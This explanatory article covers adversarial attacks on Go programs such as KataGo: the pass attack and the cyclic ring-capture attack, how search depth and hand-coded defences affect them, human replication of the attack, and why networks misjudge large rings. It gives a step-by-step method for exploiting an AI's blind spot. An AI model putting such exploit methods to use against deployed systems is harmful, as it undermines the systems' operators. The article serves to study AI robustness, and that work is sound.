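Wang and colleagues analysed 250 games between the adversary and KataGo playing without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, its value output estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent. On average it predicted a lead of about 134 points when it was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's value output estimated its chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, very close to the actual 98.8. A much smaller network could therefore learn to judge these positions correctly, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because such positions look very different from those in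 its self-play.

The third player in the loop was Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go. He beat the adversary by 314.5 points in one game and 253.5 in another, according to the *Human games* page of FAR AI, a research organisation that several of the researchers belong to. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage because its search modelled Wang as KataGo playing without search. This probably made little difference, since the adversary relies on its opponent passing too early and Wang knew not to.

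The attack was also specific to the network the adversary was training against. As the adversary moved on to later victims in the curriculum, its win rate against the first, weaker network fell to about 22 per cent.

The adversary's general plan is simple, but it probably also chooses its moves in a way that makes KataGo more likely to pass. Wang and colleagues wrote some simple attacks by hand to compare with it. The best of these, which plays random legal moves as near the edge as possible, won 45 per cent of its games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of komi, and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. One of the researchers, who was weaker than 20 kyu, also tried to copy the adversary's strategy. He lost to KataGo in its experimental settings, but won by 18.5 points against a KataGo bot without search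 that was set to pass more readily for human opponents.

### Why a little search stops it

By searching before it passes, KataGo could find that if its opponent passes too, the game ends and KataGo loses. Without search it never checks this, and with very little search it may not reach that position, especially if its policy output rates the opponent's pass as unlikely.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate, sample variant | Adversary's win rate, recursive variant |
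|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% (160 games) | not needed |
| 8 | 15.3% | 87.8% |
| 16 | not given | 8% |

When KataGo used 8 visits, giving the adversary more search did not help. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. KataGo becomes superhuman only at about 128 visits, so the pass attack never beat it at superhuman strength.

The 2022 version of the paper claimed that the attack worked against more search, with a win rate above 99 per cent at 32 visits using the recursive variant and 54 per cent at 64 visits when the adversary used 4,096 visits of the sample variant. According to a commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs*, a discussion on LessWrong, Wu tried to reproduce the result and found that the adversary's positions did make the network more likely to pass, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing. He reportedly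 thought that a bug in KataGo's match code was a plausible cause. The 2023 figures are much lower and closer to what he found, so they are more reliable.

### Did KataGo lose on a technicality?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. By the rules people use, the adversary's scattered stones are dead and KataGo wins by a huge margin. If an opponent disputed this, the players would resume the game and KataGo would capture the stones. Some commenters on LessWrong argued that KataGo had good reason to pass, since passing makes it pleasant for people to play against. In their view, the researchers had beaten it at a game it was not trying to play. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* partly concedes this, saying KataGo's confidence is "in a way" right, since it could easily capture most of the stones.

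One of the paper's authors replied in the same discussion. KataGo's network takes the current rules as input, and it trained under many rule sets, none more common than the experiment's. The team configured KataGo to use the experiment's rules and left its early-passing option off. KataGo would not have won the published example games under any area-scoring rule set it has supported, because its surrounding stones were not pass-alive.

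KataGo's behaviour with search supports this reply. A few more visits are enough for it to find that passing loses. If it were simply playing by different rules, more search would not change its decision to pass. One Go player who had called the result an artefact of the scoring system withdrew the objection after checking the definition of pass-alive, and concluded that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions.

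Another commenter accepted the rules argument but still doubted that the weakness mattered. The commenter argued that the network suggests moves for the search to check and does not need to be right about everything. Positions like these may have been so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn them, and training it on them might use up capacity that would be more useful elsewhere. The commenter compared this with training drivers for a road strewn with lifelike dummies of children and a few real children. Extra lessons could prepare drivers for that road but might make them drive worse on ordinary ones.

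The claim that KataGo was playing under unfamiliar rules is wrong, but it is fair to object that the pass attack has little practical importance, since few people run KataGo with as little search as the attack requires. The attack shows that a network of roughly professional strength can predict an almost certain win in a game it is about to lose, but not that a superhuman player has a weakness.

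### Blocking the pass

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a simple hand-coded defence. After its search finishes, the program can pass only if it has no legal moves left or its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. KataGo already had code for finding that territory, based on an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976. In the 6×6 example, the defence would force Black to keep playing, giving it many moves in which to capture C5.

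The pass adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the defended network, even when the network played without search. This confirmed that the adversary had been winning because KataGo passed too early, not because of some other mistake.

The defence has drawbacks. KataGo has to play on long after a game is decided, which is tedious for a human opponent. It also creates a new weakness in seki, a standoff in which neither side can move first without losing its stones. In one example, KataGo as Black is ahead and should pass. Without the defence, at 128 visits, it passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the defence, it has to play into the seki, White captures its stones, and Black loses by 25.5 points.

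The team discovered this problem when they trained another adversary against the defended network, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. The adversary learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly. It beat the defended KataGo but lost to the undefended one, so the patch had introduced the flaw it exploited.

The defence was mainly meant to stop new adversaries from settling on the same trick and, as FAR AI describes it, to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack". Wang and colleagues repeated the training from random weights with the defence switched on for every victim, using the longer curriculum ending at 131,072 visits. This produced the original cyclic adversary, which beat KataGo with and without the defence by capturing large rings of its stones.

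## How does the cyclic attack win, and does deeper search stop it?

The original cyclic adversary plays badly for most of the game and wins with one large capture. It places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to rescue it.

The position below is an invented example of the final stage of the attack. KataGo plays Black (X), the adversary plays White (O), and it is Black's turn. Column A is the edge of the board, and White's outer stones have plenty of liberties beyond the diagram.

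```
5  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  O
4  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
3  X  O  O  O  O  .  X  O
2  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
1  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  O
   A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H
```

The ring of 16 black stones and the four white stones inside it each have one liberty left, at F3. If Black plays there, it captures the white stones, which leaves enough space for two eyes, so the ring lives. If Black plays anywhere else, White plays F3 and captures the whole ring. That move also leaves White's inner stones without a liberty, but they survive because a player's captures take effect first.

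In games against the adversary, KataGo usually has many chances to make the saving move. Tseng and colleagues point out that the inner group has few liberties and no defense, so an amateur can defeat the attack by capturing the group in time.

### One game, move by move

A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analysed a game that shows the adversary's typical behaviour. KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move and the hand-coded defence against early passing.

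The adversary's first moves were odd and weak. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent, and the expert thought a human in its position would also have had a large advantage in a high-level match.

At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary began building a four-stone square that was dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it ignores some moves there.

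From move 74, the adversary used the "dead" stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left over more than 100 moves. Along the way, it led KataGo to form an isolated group that looped around and connected to itself.

On its turn at move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and gone on to win by a huge margin. The expert judged that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo never had a chance to recover.

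For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. FAR AI notes that the estimate can stay high many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

Wang and colleagues measured this with a standard penalty for wrong predictions, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program gave the actual result. A program that gives itself a 50 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens, and one that loses after giving itself 99 per cent gets 4.6. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's penalty at 4,096 visits stayed above its usual level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. In some games its estimate also swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

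The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo escape. Some of these mistakes came from the adversary's search, which assumed that KataGo would not look ahead and therefore would not defend.

In the other six games KataGo broke through the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. These games are weak evidence that it understood the threat, because the same moves would also make sense for a player who was far ahead and tidying up.

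### How often it wins, and at what cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below, and its opponent was always the 2022 KataGo network.

| KataGo's visits per move | Defence against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
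| 1,000,000 | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is stronger than any human at about 128 visits or more, so the cyclic attack, unlike the pass attack, beats it at superhuman strength. The adversary trained only against defended networks, so it could have learned to exploit some oddity of the defence. It did slightly better in matches with the defence switched off, which rules that out.

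The results at one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each. The 82 per cent win rate at one million is compatible with a true rate of roughly 69 to 91 per cent, and the 72 per cent at ten million with roughly 57 to 84. The drop between them could therefore be chance, but the drop from 97.3 per cent is too large to be explained by chance. Wang and colleagues ran these searches on many parallel threads, 10 for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million, to finish the games in a reasonable time. Parallel threads usually make KataGo somewhat weaker at the same number of visits.

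Most of the games end by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, the researchers' page of game records, lists ten games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven by more than 100 points and one by 47.5, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it either captures a huge group or loses nearly everything. The attack also needs a large enough board, and the adversary did not set up the ring on boards smaller than 12×12.

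The win rate gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Two perfect players who share the colours equally average 0.5 a game, so:

$$\text{exploitability} \;\ge\; 0.973 - 0.5 = 0.473$$

The maximum on this scale is 0.5. On the scale used earlier, where a loss counts as −1, the same result is 0.946 out of 1. Sampling error is small, since 973 wins in 1,000 games put the true win rate between about 96 and 98 per cent.

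The same calculation for KataGo at ten million visits gives only 0.22. This is a weaker lower bound, but it doesn't show that KataGo is less exploitable with that much search, because the adversary had trained against at most 131,072 visits. An adversary trained against ten million might win more often.

Wang and colleagues judged how hard the weakness was to find by comparing the compute used to train the adversary and KataGo. The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the 15,881 they estimated as a minimum for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later put the same network's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the proportion to about 10 per cent.

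Much of this computation added little to the adversary's win rate against the defended network at 4,096 visits. One earlier version already won 64.6 per cent of its games after 750 GPU-days, and another won 94 per cent after 1,206. Those amounts of computation are 4.7 and 7.6 per cent of Wang and colleagues' estimate for training KataGo. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised the win rate by less than two percentage points, although they included the training against deeper search.

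The adversary also takes little compute to run. Against KataGo at ten million visits, it examined about one position for every 17,000 that KataGo did. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and beyond 600 its results levelled off or got worse.

### The adversary is a weak player

Tony Wang, the novice who beat the pass adversary, also beat the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. These margins were much smaller than those against the pass adversary, so the cyclic adversary plays somewhat more like a normal opponent.

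In a larger public test, the researchers ran the adversary for a month as a bot on KGS under the name Adversary 0. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

Elo ratings can't describe these results. By Tseng and colleagues' figures, the 2022 KataGo network has a rating of about 5,120 with 4,096 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top human. The adversary's 97.3 per cent win rate against this network corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. With an implied rating of about 5,740, the adversary should beat every human, but it loses to beginners.

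The adversary's search had the wrong model of its human opponents, as in the pass adversary's games against Wang. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model would have helped much, since the adversary's attacks transferred poorly even between KataGo networks. For example, an adversary trained against a late network did well against a moderately earlier one but not against a very early one.

### Why a ring is hard to find by search

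The pass attack's trap was shallow enough for a little search to find. A ring can take far more reading.

In the diagram above, search also needs to look only two moves ahead to find the danger, a black move elsewhere and then White's capture at F3. In a deeper trap, the ring still has several liberties and White needs a series of moves to fill them, but Black can no longer prevent the capture. To find this out, the search has to follow the right sequence almost to its end. At each position along the way, the value output may still show a near-certain win for Black, so nothing directs the search further down that line.

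The amount of searching grows quickly with depth. If there were three plausible moves at every turn, there would be 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 sequences of six moves and 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 sequences of eight, nine times as many. These figures are only an illustration, because KataGo's search doesn't try every sequence equally.

Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose the search examines 1,000 positions beyond a move. If the network misjudges the ring and values 990 of them at 0.99, but correctly values the other ten at 0, a loss, the move's average is still 0.98. The average falls only when many more playouts reach the losing positions.

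### Testing search on lost positions

The win rates in the table fall as KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that search improves its judgement of rings. More search also makes the adversary's model of KataGo less accurate, which alone might weaken the attack. Deep search also takes the games further from those the adversary trained on. And a KataGo that searches deeply might simply form fewer rings, without judging them any better.

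Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo on fixed positions. They took ten games that KataGo, playing at 1,600 visits, had lost to an older version of the adversary that had trained against no more than 256 visits. In each game the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the team gave KataGo more visits there to see which move it preferred. Some of the moves were inconclusive because they only postponed the decision.

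| KataGo's visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This test is better evidence than the win rates, because the adversary isn't involved and the ring is already on the board. With about 300 times its original search, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But the sample is small, and the expert had picked positions with clearly right and wrong moves, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other positions. KataGo also needed a lot of search to find moves that an amateur could have found.

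The fully trained adversary gave KataGo harder problems. Wang and colleagues measured the difference by moves-to-capture, the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. They counted the moves in the fastest route to capture, plus any delaying moves KataGo actually played. A higher number means KataGo has to look further ahead to see the danger in time to avoid it.

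The researchers compared 25 games that the older adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 that the fully trained adversary won at ten million. Moves-to-capture averaged 6.36 in the first set and 8.36 in the second. If the two sets did not really differ, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. The expert also found the positions in the second set more complex.

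In six games of the first set, the gap was only three moves, while no game in the second set had a gap below five. The researchers also tested KataGo on those six short traps, and it found the winning move in two of them with 50,000 visits, in four with 250,000 and in five with 500,000. In the last position, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. Traps this short would therefore rarely work against KataGo at ten million visits.

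One explanation is that the adversary learned to set deeper traps during its later training, when it faced KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. Another is that KataGo escapes the shallow traps at ten million visits, so the games the adversary wins contain mostly deep ones even if the adversary learned nothing new. Wang and colleagues think this selection effect plays only a small part, because the adversary still wins about three-quarters of its games at that setting.

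### How the traps became deeper

The adversary's training history supports the first explanation. The expert sampled games at intervals of about a tenth of the 545-million-step training run. Early on, the adversary beat only the weakest KataGo network, and the expert could not describe any pattern in its wins.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. It lured KataGo into making one large group with few liberties, and surrounded the group with kos and with single stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. KataGo often lost the group by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two parts connected. Most of these groups weren't rings. Avoiding the trap took very little lookahead, since KataGo could usually save the group until just before the capture, and at 4,096 visits it won nearly every game.

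The weakest network became harder to beat during this stage. According to the expert, this was because it played more defensive moves when far ahead, whether or not it needed them, and some happened to save the group. Human beginners do the same when they can't tell whether a group is in danger.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search until almost 500 million steps, and the expert thinks this was mainly because its traps were too shallow. Successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need a moves-to-capture of at least three. Near the end of training, the moves-to-capture increased, and the adversary began to beat KataGo consistently at higher visit counts.

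### What more search can and cannot do

In the hardest test, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions. The positions came from games it had lost to the adversary at a million visits, and each was KataGo's last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is a thousand times more search than KataGo had in those games, and about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments. The five don't represent all cyclic positions, though, because Wang and colleagues selected ones where a million visits had already failed.

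Even ten million visits is too much for most uses, because one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits when it beat four professionals. Half a million visits is more practical, and it would have saved KataGo in most of the positions from the older adversary's games.

How much search helps also depends on the attack. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against a KataGo network that had been through repeated rounds of adversarial training (training on examples of attacks). The adversaries won 81 and 91 per cent of their games when the network used 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent when it used 4,096. Another of their adversaries, which attacked the official KataGo network of May 2024, won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. All three adversaries relied on rings, and none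 had trained against a network using more than 1,024 visits.

Tseng and colleagues couldn't reliably predict which attacks would survive deeper search. They suggest that the total amount of training or the adversary version it started from may matter, but their runs don't fit either explanation neatly. A developer who finds that extra search stops one ring attack therefore can't assume it will stop others.

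They also propose a way to judge whether a program makes good use of extra search. As KataGo searches more, it beats a copy of itself with fixed search more often, and the amount of search this takes is the baseline. If KataGo needs more search than that to beat an adversary, search does less to fix its mistakes than it does in ordinary play. KataGo needed more search than the baseline to beat their strongest adversaries, although those adversaries are much weaker players.

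With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, whatever its network's errors, because it could follow every line to the end of the game. At practical levels, more search lowers the adversary's win rate and increases the compute needed to train an adversary. Wang and colleagues recommend search as one useful protection, but they expect that removing the weakness by search alone would take revolutionary hardware progress.

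## Can people use the attack, and is KataGo still superhuman?

A person can use the cyclic attack without a computer, although the original adversary needed long training to find it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records, then played it himself. He is an amateur 6 dan, according to *Game analysis*, a page of commentary on the project's website.

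### How a person carries it out

The attack by hand goes in four steps.

1. The attacker builds a small inner group in an area where KataGo is strong. By ordinary standards the group looks dead.
2. The attacker lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's wall has to close on itself and form a ring. If the wall also connects to a safe group elsewhere, the attacker can't capture it.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside, cuts it off from KataGo's other stones, and fills its liberties one by one. The inner group has to stay on the board the whole time.
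4. Meanwhile, the attacker holds enough of the rest of the board to win once the ring is gone.

The fourth step matters because KataGo gains points elsewhere while the attacker is busy around the ring. Suppose the ring has 30 stones and encloses 10 points that KataGo expects to own. If the attacker captures the ring, those 40 points move from KataGo's total to the attacker's, which changes the margin by 80. An attacker who was 70 points behind now wins by 10, but one who was 90 behind still loses by 10. (These numbers are invented.)

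### Pelrine's games

Pelrine's longest series was on KGS against JBXKata005, a bot running a customised version of KataGo. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. The researchers had no connection with it, and Pelrine played under the server's normal conditions for human players.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | even games | won 14 of 15 |
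| JBXKata005 | Pelrine gave it 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | won at each handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | won 6 of 9 |

In the one game he lost to JBXKata005, he captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The tactic therefore worked in all 15 games, according to FAR AI. Fifteen games is a small sample, but his true win rate was probably still above about 68 per cent.

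Pelrine's most striking win came after he gave KataGo a nine-stone handicap. A top human player with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or program, virtually every time. A big handicap makes the attack harder, because the captured ring has to be worth more than the whole head start, but it doesn't help KataGo detect the danger.

The games at 100,000 visits address the objection that the KGS bot may have been searching too little, because at that setting KataGo is far beyond the best humans in ordinary play. In one of these games it used a network that Wu had just trained for a tournament, which FAR AI expected to be at least as strong as the 2022 KataGo network. Single games show that a person can win at this setting, but not how often.

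The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023, reporting that Pelrine, who was one level below the top amateur ranking, had "comprehensively defeated" a top program. It also said that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, shared the weakness, but Pelrine's games can't support that claim because he played only Go programs. Pelrine had only studied the adversary's records before the games, but Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick* said that he used suggestions from another program, which could give the impression that a computer was helping him as he played.

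Pelrine told the Financial Times that the tactic is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha.Media's account of the interview. Headlines that called him an amateur may have made it sound easier than it is. A 2023 LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, warned readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves and compared his rank to an international master's in chess.

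Some Go players asked which version of KataGo Pelrine had beaten. By then Wu had begun to retrain KataGo against the attack. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one player supposed that the KataGo bots on KGS had not yet received the update. If so, Pelrine's 14 wins were against a version without that training. In March 2024 he also beat a network that had trained on cyclic positions, but it was playing without search, and FAR AI describes the tactic as difficult for people to learn when the network searches more.

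Other people soon repeated the attack. In April 2023 Nick Sibicky, who teaches Go on YouTube, demonstrated it against one of the strongest programs in a video, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter. The attack ends in an ordinary capture, so the earlier complaint about scoring rules doesn't apply.

### Do other programs have the same weakness?

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not played during training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent), compared with 97.3 per cent against the 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits. Allowing for chance, its true win rates were probably between 3 and 12 per cent against Leela Zero and between 1 and 8 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

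These rates are low, but much too high for a player of the adversary's general ability. On the Elo scale, someone who wins 3.5 per cent of games against an opponent is about 576 points weaker. A player that far below the top human would be rated about 3,270, well inside the world's top 500. The adversary loses to novices, so ordinary skill can't explain its five wins against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than the top human.

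The adversary also continually mispredicted the moves of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because, as Wang and colleagues explain, its search modeled them with KataGo's network. Pelrine understood the purpose of the trap and could adjust when Leela Zero replied differently, which probably helps explain why he won 6 of 9 games while the adversary won 8 of 132. The comparison is rough, since nine games is a small sample and he is a far better Go player than the adversary.

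Wu found more direct evidence that the programs share the flaw. He ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, by hand on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He allowed that programs with different styles might differ in how readily they form rings, but he thought the adversary's win rates were low mainly because it had trained against KataGo instead of the others. Training a new adversary against Leela Zero would test that explanation.

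People have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI (a research program based on Leela Zero) and Tencent's FineArt. Wang and colleagues list these wins but don't give game counts, so the list doesn't show how vulnerable each program is.

FineArt matters most here because Tencent has not published its network, so an attacker couldn't have trained an adversary against it the way the researchers did against KataGo. But people could learn the idea behind the attack from KataGo's public games and try it on FineArt. Wang and colleagues point out that this raises the threat, because an attacker can develop an attack on an open system and use it against a closed one.

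### Ke Jie's remarks in August 2026

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost all three games of his 2017 match against AlphaGo. He has said he would have had little confidence even with a three-stone handicap. In August 2026 he told livestream viewers that people had found a weakness in the strongest programs and could now more or less beat them by playing dumb.

ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) gives his explanation. Researchers had set a very weak program against a strong one, and people then discovered that they could do the same. The human plays chaotic moves, the program follows along passively, and it is slowly worn down. Ke said that this could work even after giving the program nine stones. He admitted that such a win comes from finding a bug and not from real strength, and said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time.

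Some of this closely resembles the KataGo research, especially the weak program that beats a strong one and the nine-stone handicap. But the account doesn't mention rings or name the cyclic attack, and its description of chaotic play that wears a program down could fit other tactics. The source is a user's post on a news portal about a livestream, and it cites no game that Ke won this way. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since programs built on similar methods share the flaw. Nobody can check it, though, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017 and never released it.

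### Does the word "superhuman" still fit?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the strongest Go programs are probably not superhuman, because strong human players beat them.

The post originally said that Go had been "un-solved", and a commenter objected to the term. Strictly, a game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-size board. The new title made a narrower claim about people and programs.

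In *David beats Go-liath*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus drew the milder lesson from the 14–1 result that "superhuman" intelligence isn't always what people think, even in a narrow field.

The researchers who built the attack still call KataGo superhuman. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) say in the same passage that KataGo is even stronger than AlphaGo and that an amateur defeated it. They see no contradiction because they treat average and worst-case strength as separate measures. Tseng and colleagues also credit Go programs with "incredible average-case capability" in a paper about how easily those programs lose. The programmer Bram Cohen similarly writes in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that AI plays Go far better than any human but has weaknesses that let people defeat it.

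Neither side disputes the game results. They disagree about which results the word should describe, and each choice has consequences.

KataGo is still superhuman if the term refers to average strength. Its ratings support this, and so does the July 2026 match, in which Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to win. But average strength doesn't guarantee good results against every opponent, and a program that is superhuman in this sense can lose 14 games out of 15 to a 6-dan amateur.

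This definition also needs a rule about which opponents count, and that rule is hard to write. Professionals study their opponents before a match, and their wins still count. Shin told Seoul Shinmun (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026) that he had planned to take advantage of KataGo's habit of playing only the moves it rates best. Pelrine also studied his opponent and played only legal moves.

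The best reason for setting Pelrine's games aside is that the cyclic attack would fail against a competent human, whereas ordinary preparation produces moves that are sound against anyone. This distinction is reasonable, but it limits the definition of "superhuman" to games against opponents who try to play sound Go, and KataGo can face opponents who don't.

This condition is easy to forget. In the same interview, Shin said that winning an even game against AI would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal. His claim fits the evidence about ordinary play but, taken literally, it was already false, because Pelrine had won 14 even games against a KataGo bot more than three years earlier.

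The LessWrong post uses something closer to a worst-case definition, in which a program is superhuman only if no human can reliably beat it. By that standard the 2022 KataGo network was never superhuman, although nobody knew this before the adversary exposed the flaw. Under this definition, nobody can ever confirm that a program is superhuman, because thousands of wins against people don't rule out a winning strategy that nobody has tried.

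The same standard is also hard to apply to people. Nobody can play huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of a professional, as the researchers did with KataGo, so nobody knows whether the best humans have habits that a weak player could exploit as reliably. Professionals do have one clear advantage, because one who fell for a trick would probably recognize it the next time.

Someone who beats KataGo is not necessarily a better player than those who can't. The top professionals lose to KataGo in even games, but they would be heavy favourites against Pelrine, who has beaten it.

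The gap between the two measures is roughly eleven handicap stones. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win two games out of three, while Pelrine won after giving KataGo nine stones. The comparison is rough because the two men faced different KataGo networks several years apart, and Pelrine's opponent was probably undefended.

The researchers' use of "superhuman" is more practical, as long as people also say that KataGo can be beaten by an attack. The LessWrong post is right that the word is misleading when people base it on ordinary games and then use it to predict results against an opponent who is looking for a flaw.

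Wu, replying under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, treated the weakness as a real fault that training could reduce. KataGo's training run had begun starting a small share of self-play games from positions that already contained rings. After two months, the network's evaluation of many such positions had changed dramatically, and it was still improving. Under the worst-case definition, whether KataGo is superhuman may therefore differ from one network to the next, and each new network needs testing by opponents who know the attack. Wu also said he was more than 70 per cent confident that the broad cause was how this type of network learns to count liberties when its training games contain few rings.

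## Why do Go programs misjudge cyclic groups?

Wu thinks KataGo's network has learned a shortcut for judging a group's safety that works on nearly every group except large rings. Other proposed causes are the type of network and the lack of rings in self-play games. These could all contribute, because a network can learn a bad shortcut and then rarely train on positions that would correct it.

### How a ring could break the count

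Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network updates the numbers stored for a point using only that point and the eight around it, so information about a distant stone mostly travels one point per layer. Wu compares this to "a game of telephone" in comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

To judge a group, the network has to add up liberties that may be far apart. Wu suggests that it does this by passing partial counts along the connected stones. At each stone, the network adds that stone's liberties to the count coming from one side and passes the sum to the other. Counts travel this way in both directions.

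A straight row of 16 black stones in which only the third and tenth touch an empty point has two liberties. The counts travel along the row and stop at the ends, after which the total at every stone stays at two, the correct number.

Now suppose the same 16 stones form a ring. X is Black and O is White.

```
7  O  O  O  .  O  O  O
6  O  X  X  X  X  X  O
5  O  X  O  O  O  X  O
4  O  X  O  .  O  X  O
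3  O  X  O  O  O  X  O
2  O  X  X  X  X  X  O
1  O  O  O  O  .  O  O
   A  B  C  D  E  F  G
```

The ring also has two liberties, at D7 and E1. (White's inner stones have a liberty at D4, which doesn't touch the ring, and the outer stones have more beyond the diagram.) But a ring has no ends, so the counts keep going round and add the same two liberties on every lap. The table gives the running total at the first stone of the row and at B6 in the ring.

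| Steps | Total in the row | Total in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 32 | 2 | 8 |
| 48 | 2 | 12 |

After 48 steps the ring seems to have 12 liberties, six times the real number. A real network wouldn't store counts this neatly, but the example shows why the error would make a ring look safe, which is the mistake KataGo makes.

Wu thinks the network may count eyes in the same way. Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he describes a shortcut that follows the group in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until the group ends. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they fit within a few layers and are so common in training that the network learns them as shapes.

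To count correctly on a large ring, the network would have to keep track of which stones and liberties it had already counted. Code that explores connected points without recording which ones it has visited has a similar flaw. It works on anything that branches like a tree but fails on loops. Wu argues that keeping track needs more memory and is harder to learn, while counting without it is right in more than 99.9 per cent of ordinary games.

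### Is the ring really the trigger?

One commenter on LessWrong doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo handles such problems well until a large ring is present.

He had also tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring but kept the inner group shut in, which is possible because stones that touch only diagonally can block an escape without being connected. The misjudgement went away across many positions, whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

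Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons. In one hand-built position, they swapped the colours of a few stones to complete or break the ring. The swap did not change the score, the liberty counts, the life or death of any group or the best next moves, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently.

These tests are good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error. They are weaker evidence of how the error arises, because any rule that goes wrong on rings would give the same results. For example, the network might have learned that closed walls are nearly always alive. Wu says he has not directly confirmed his counting rule.

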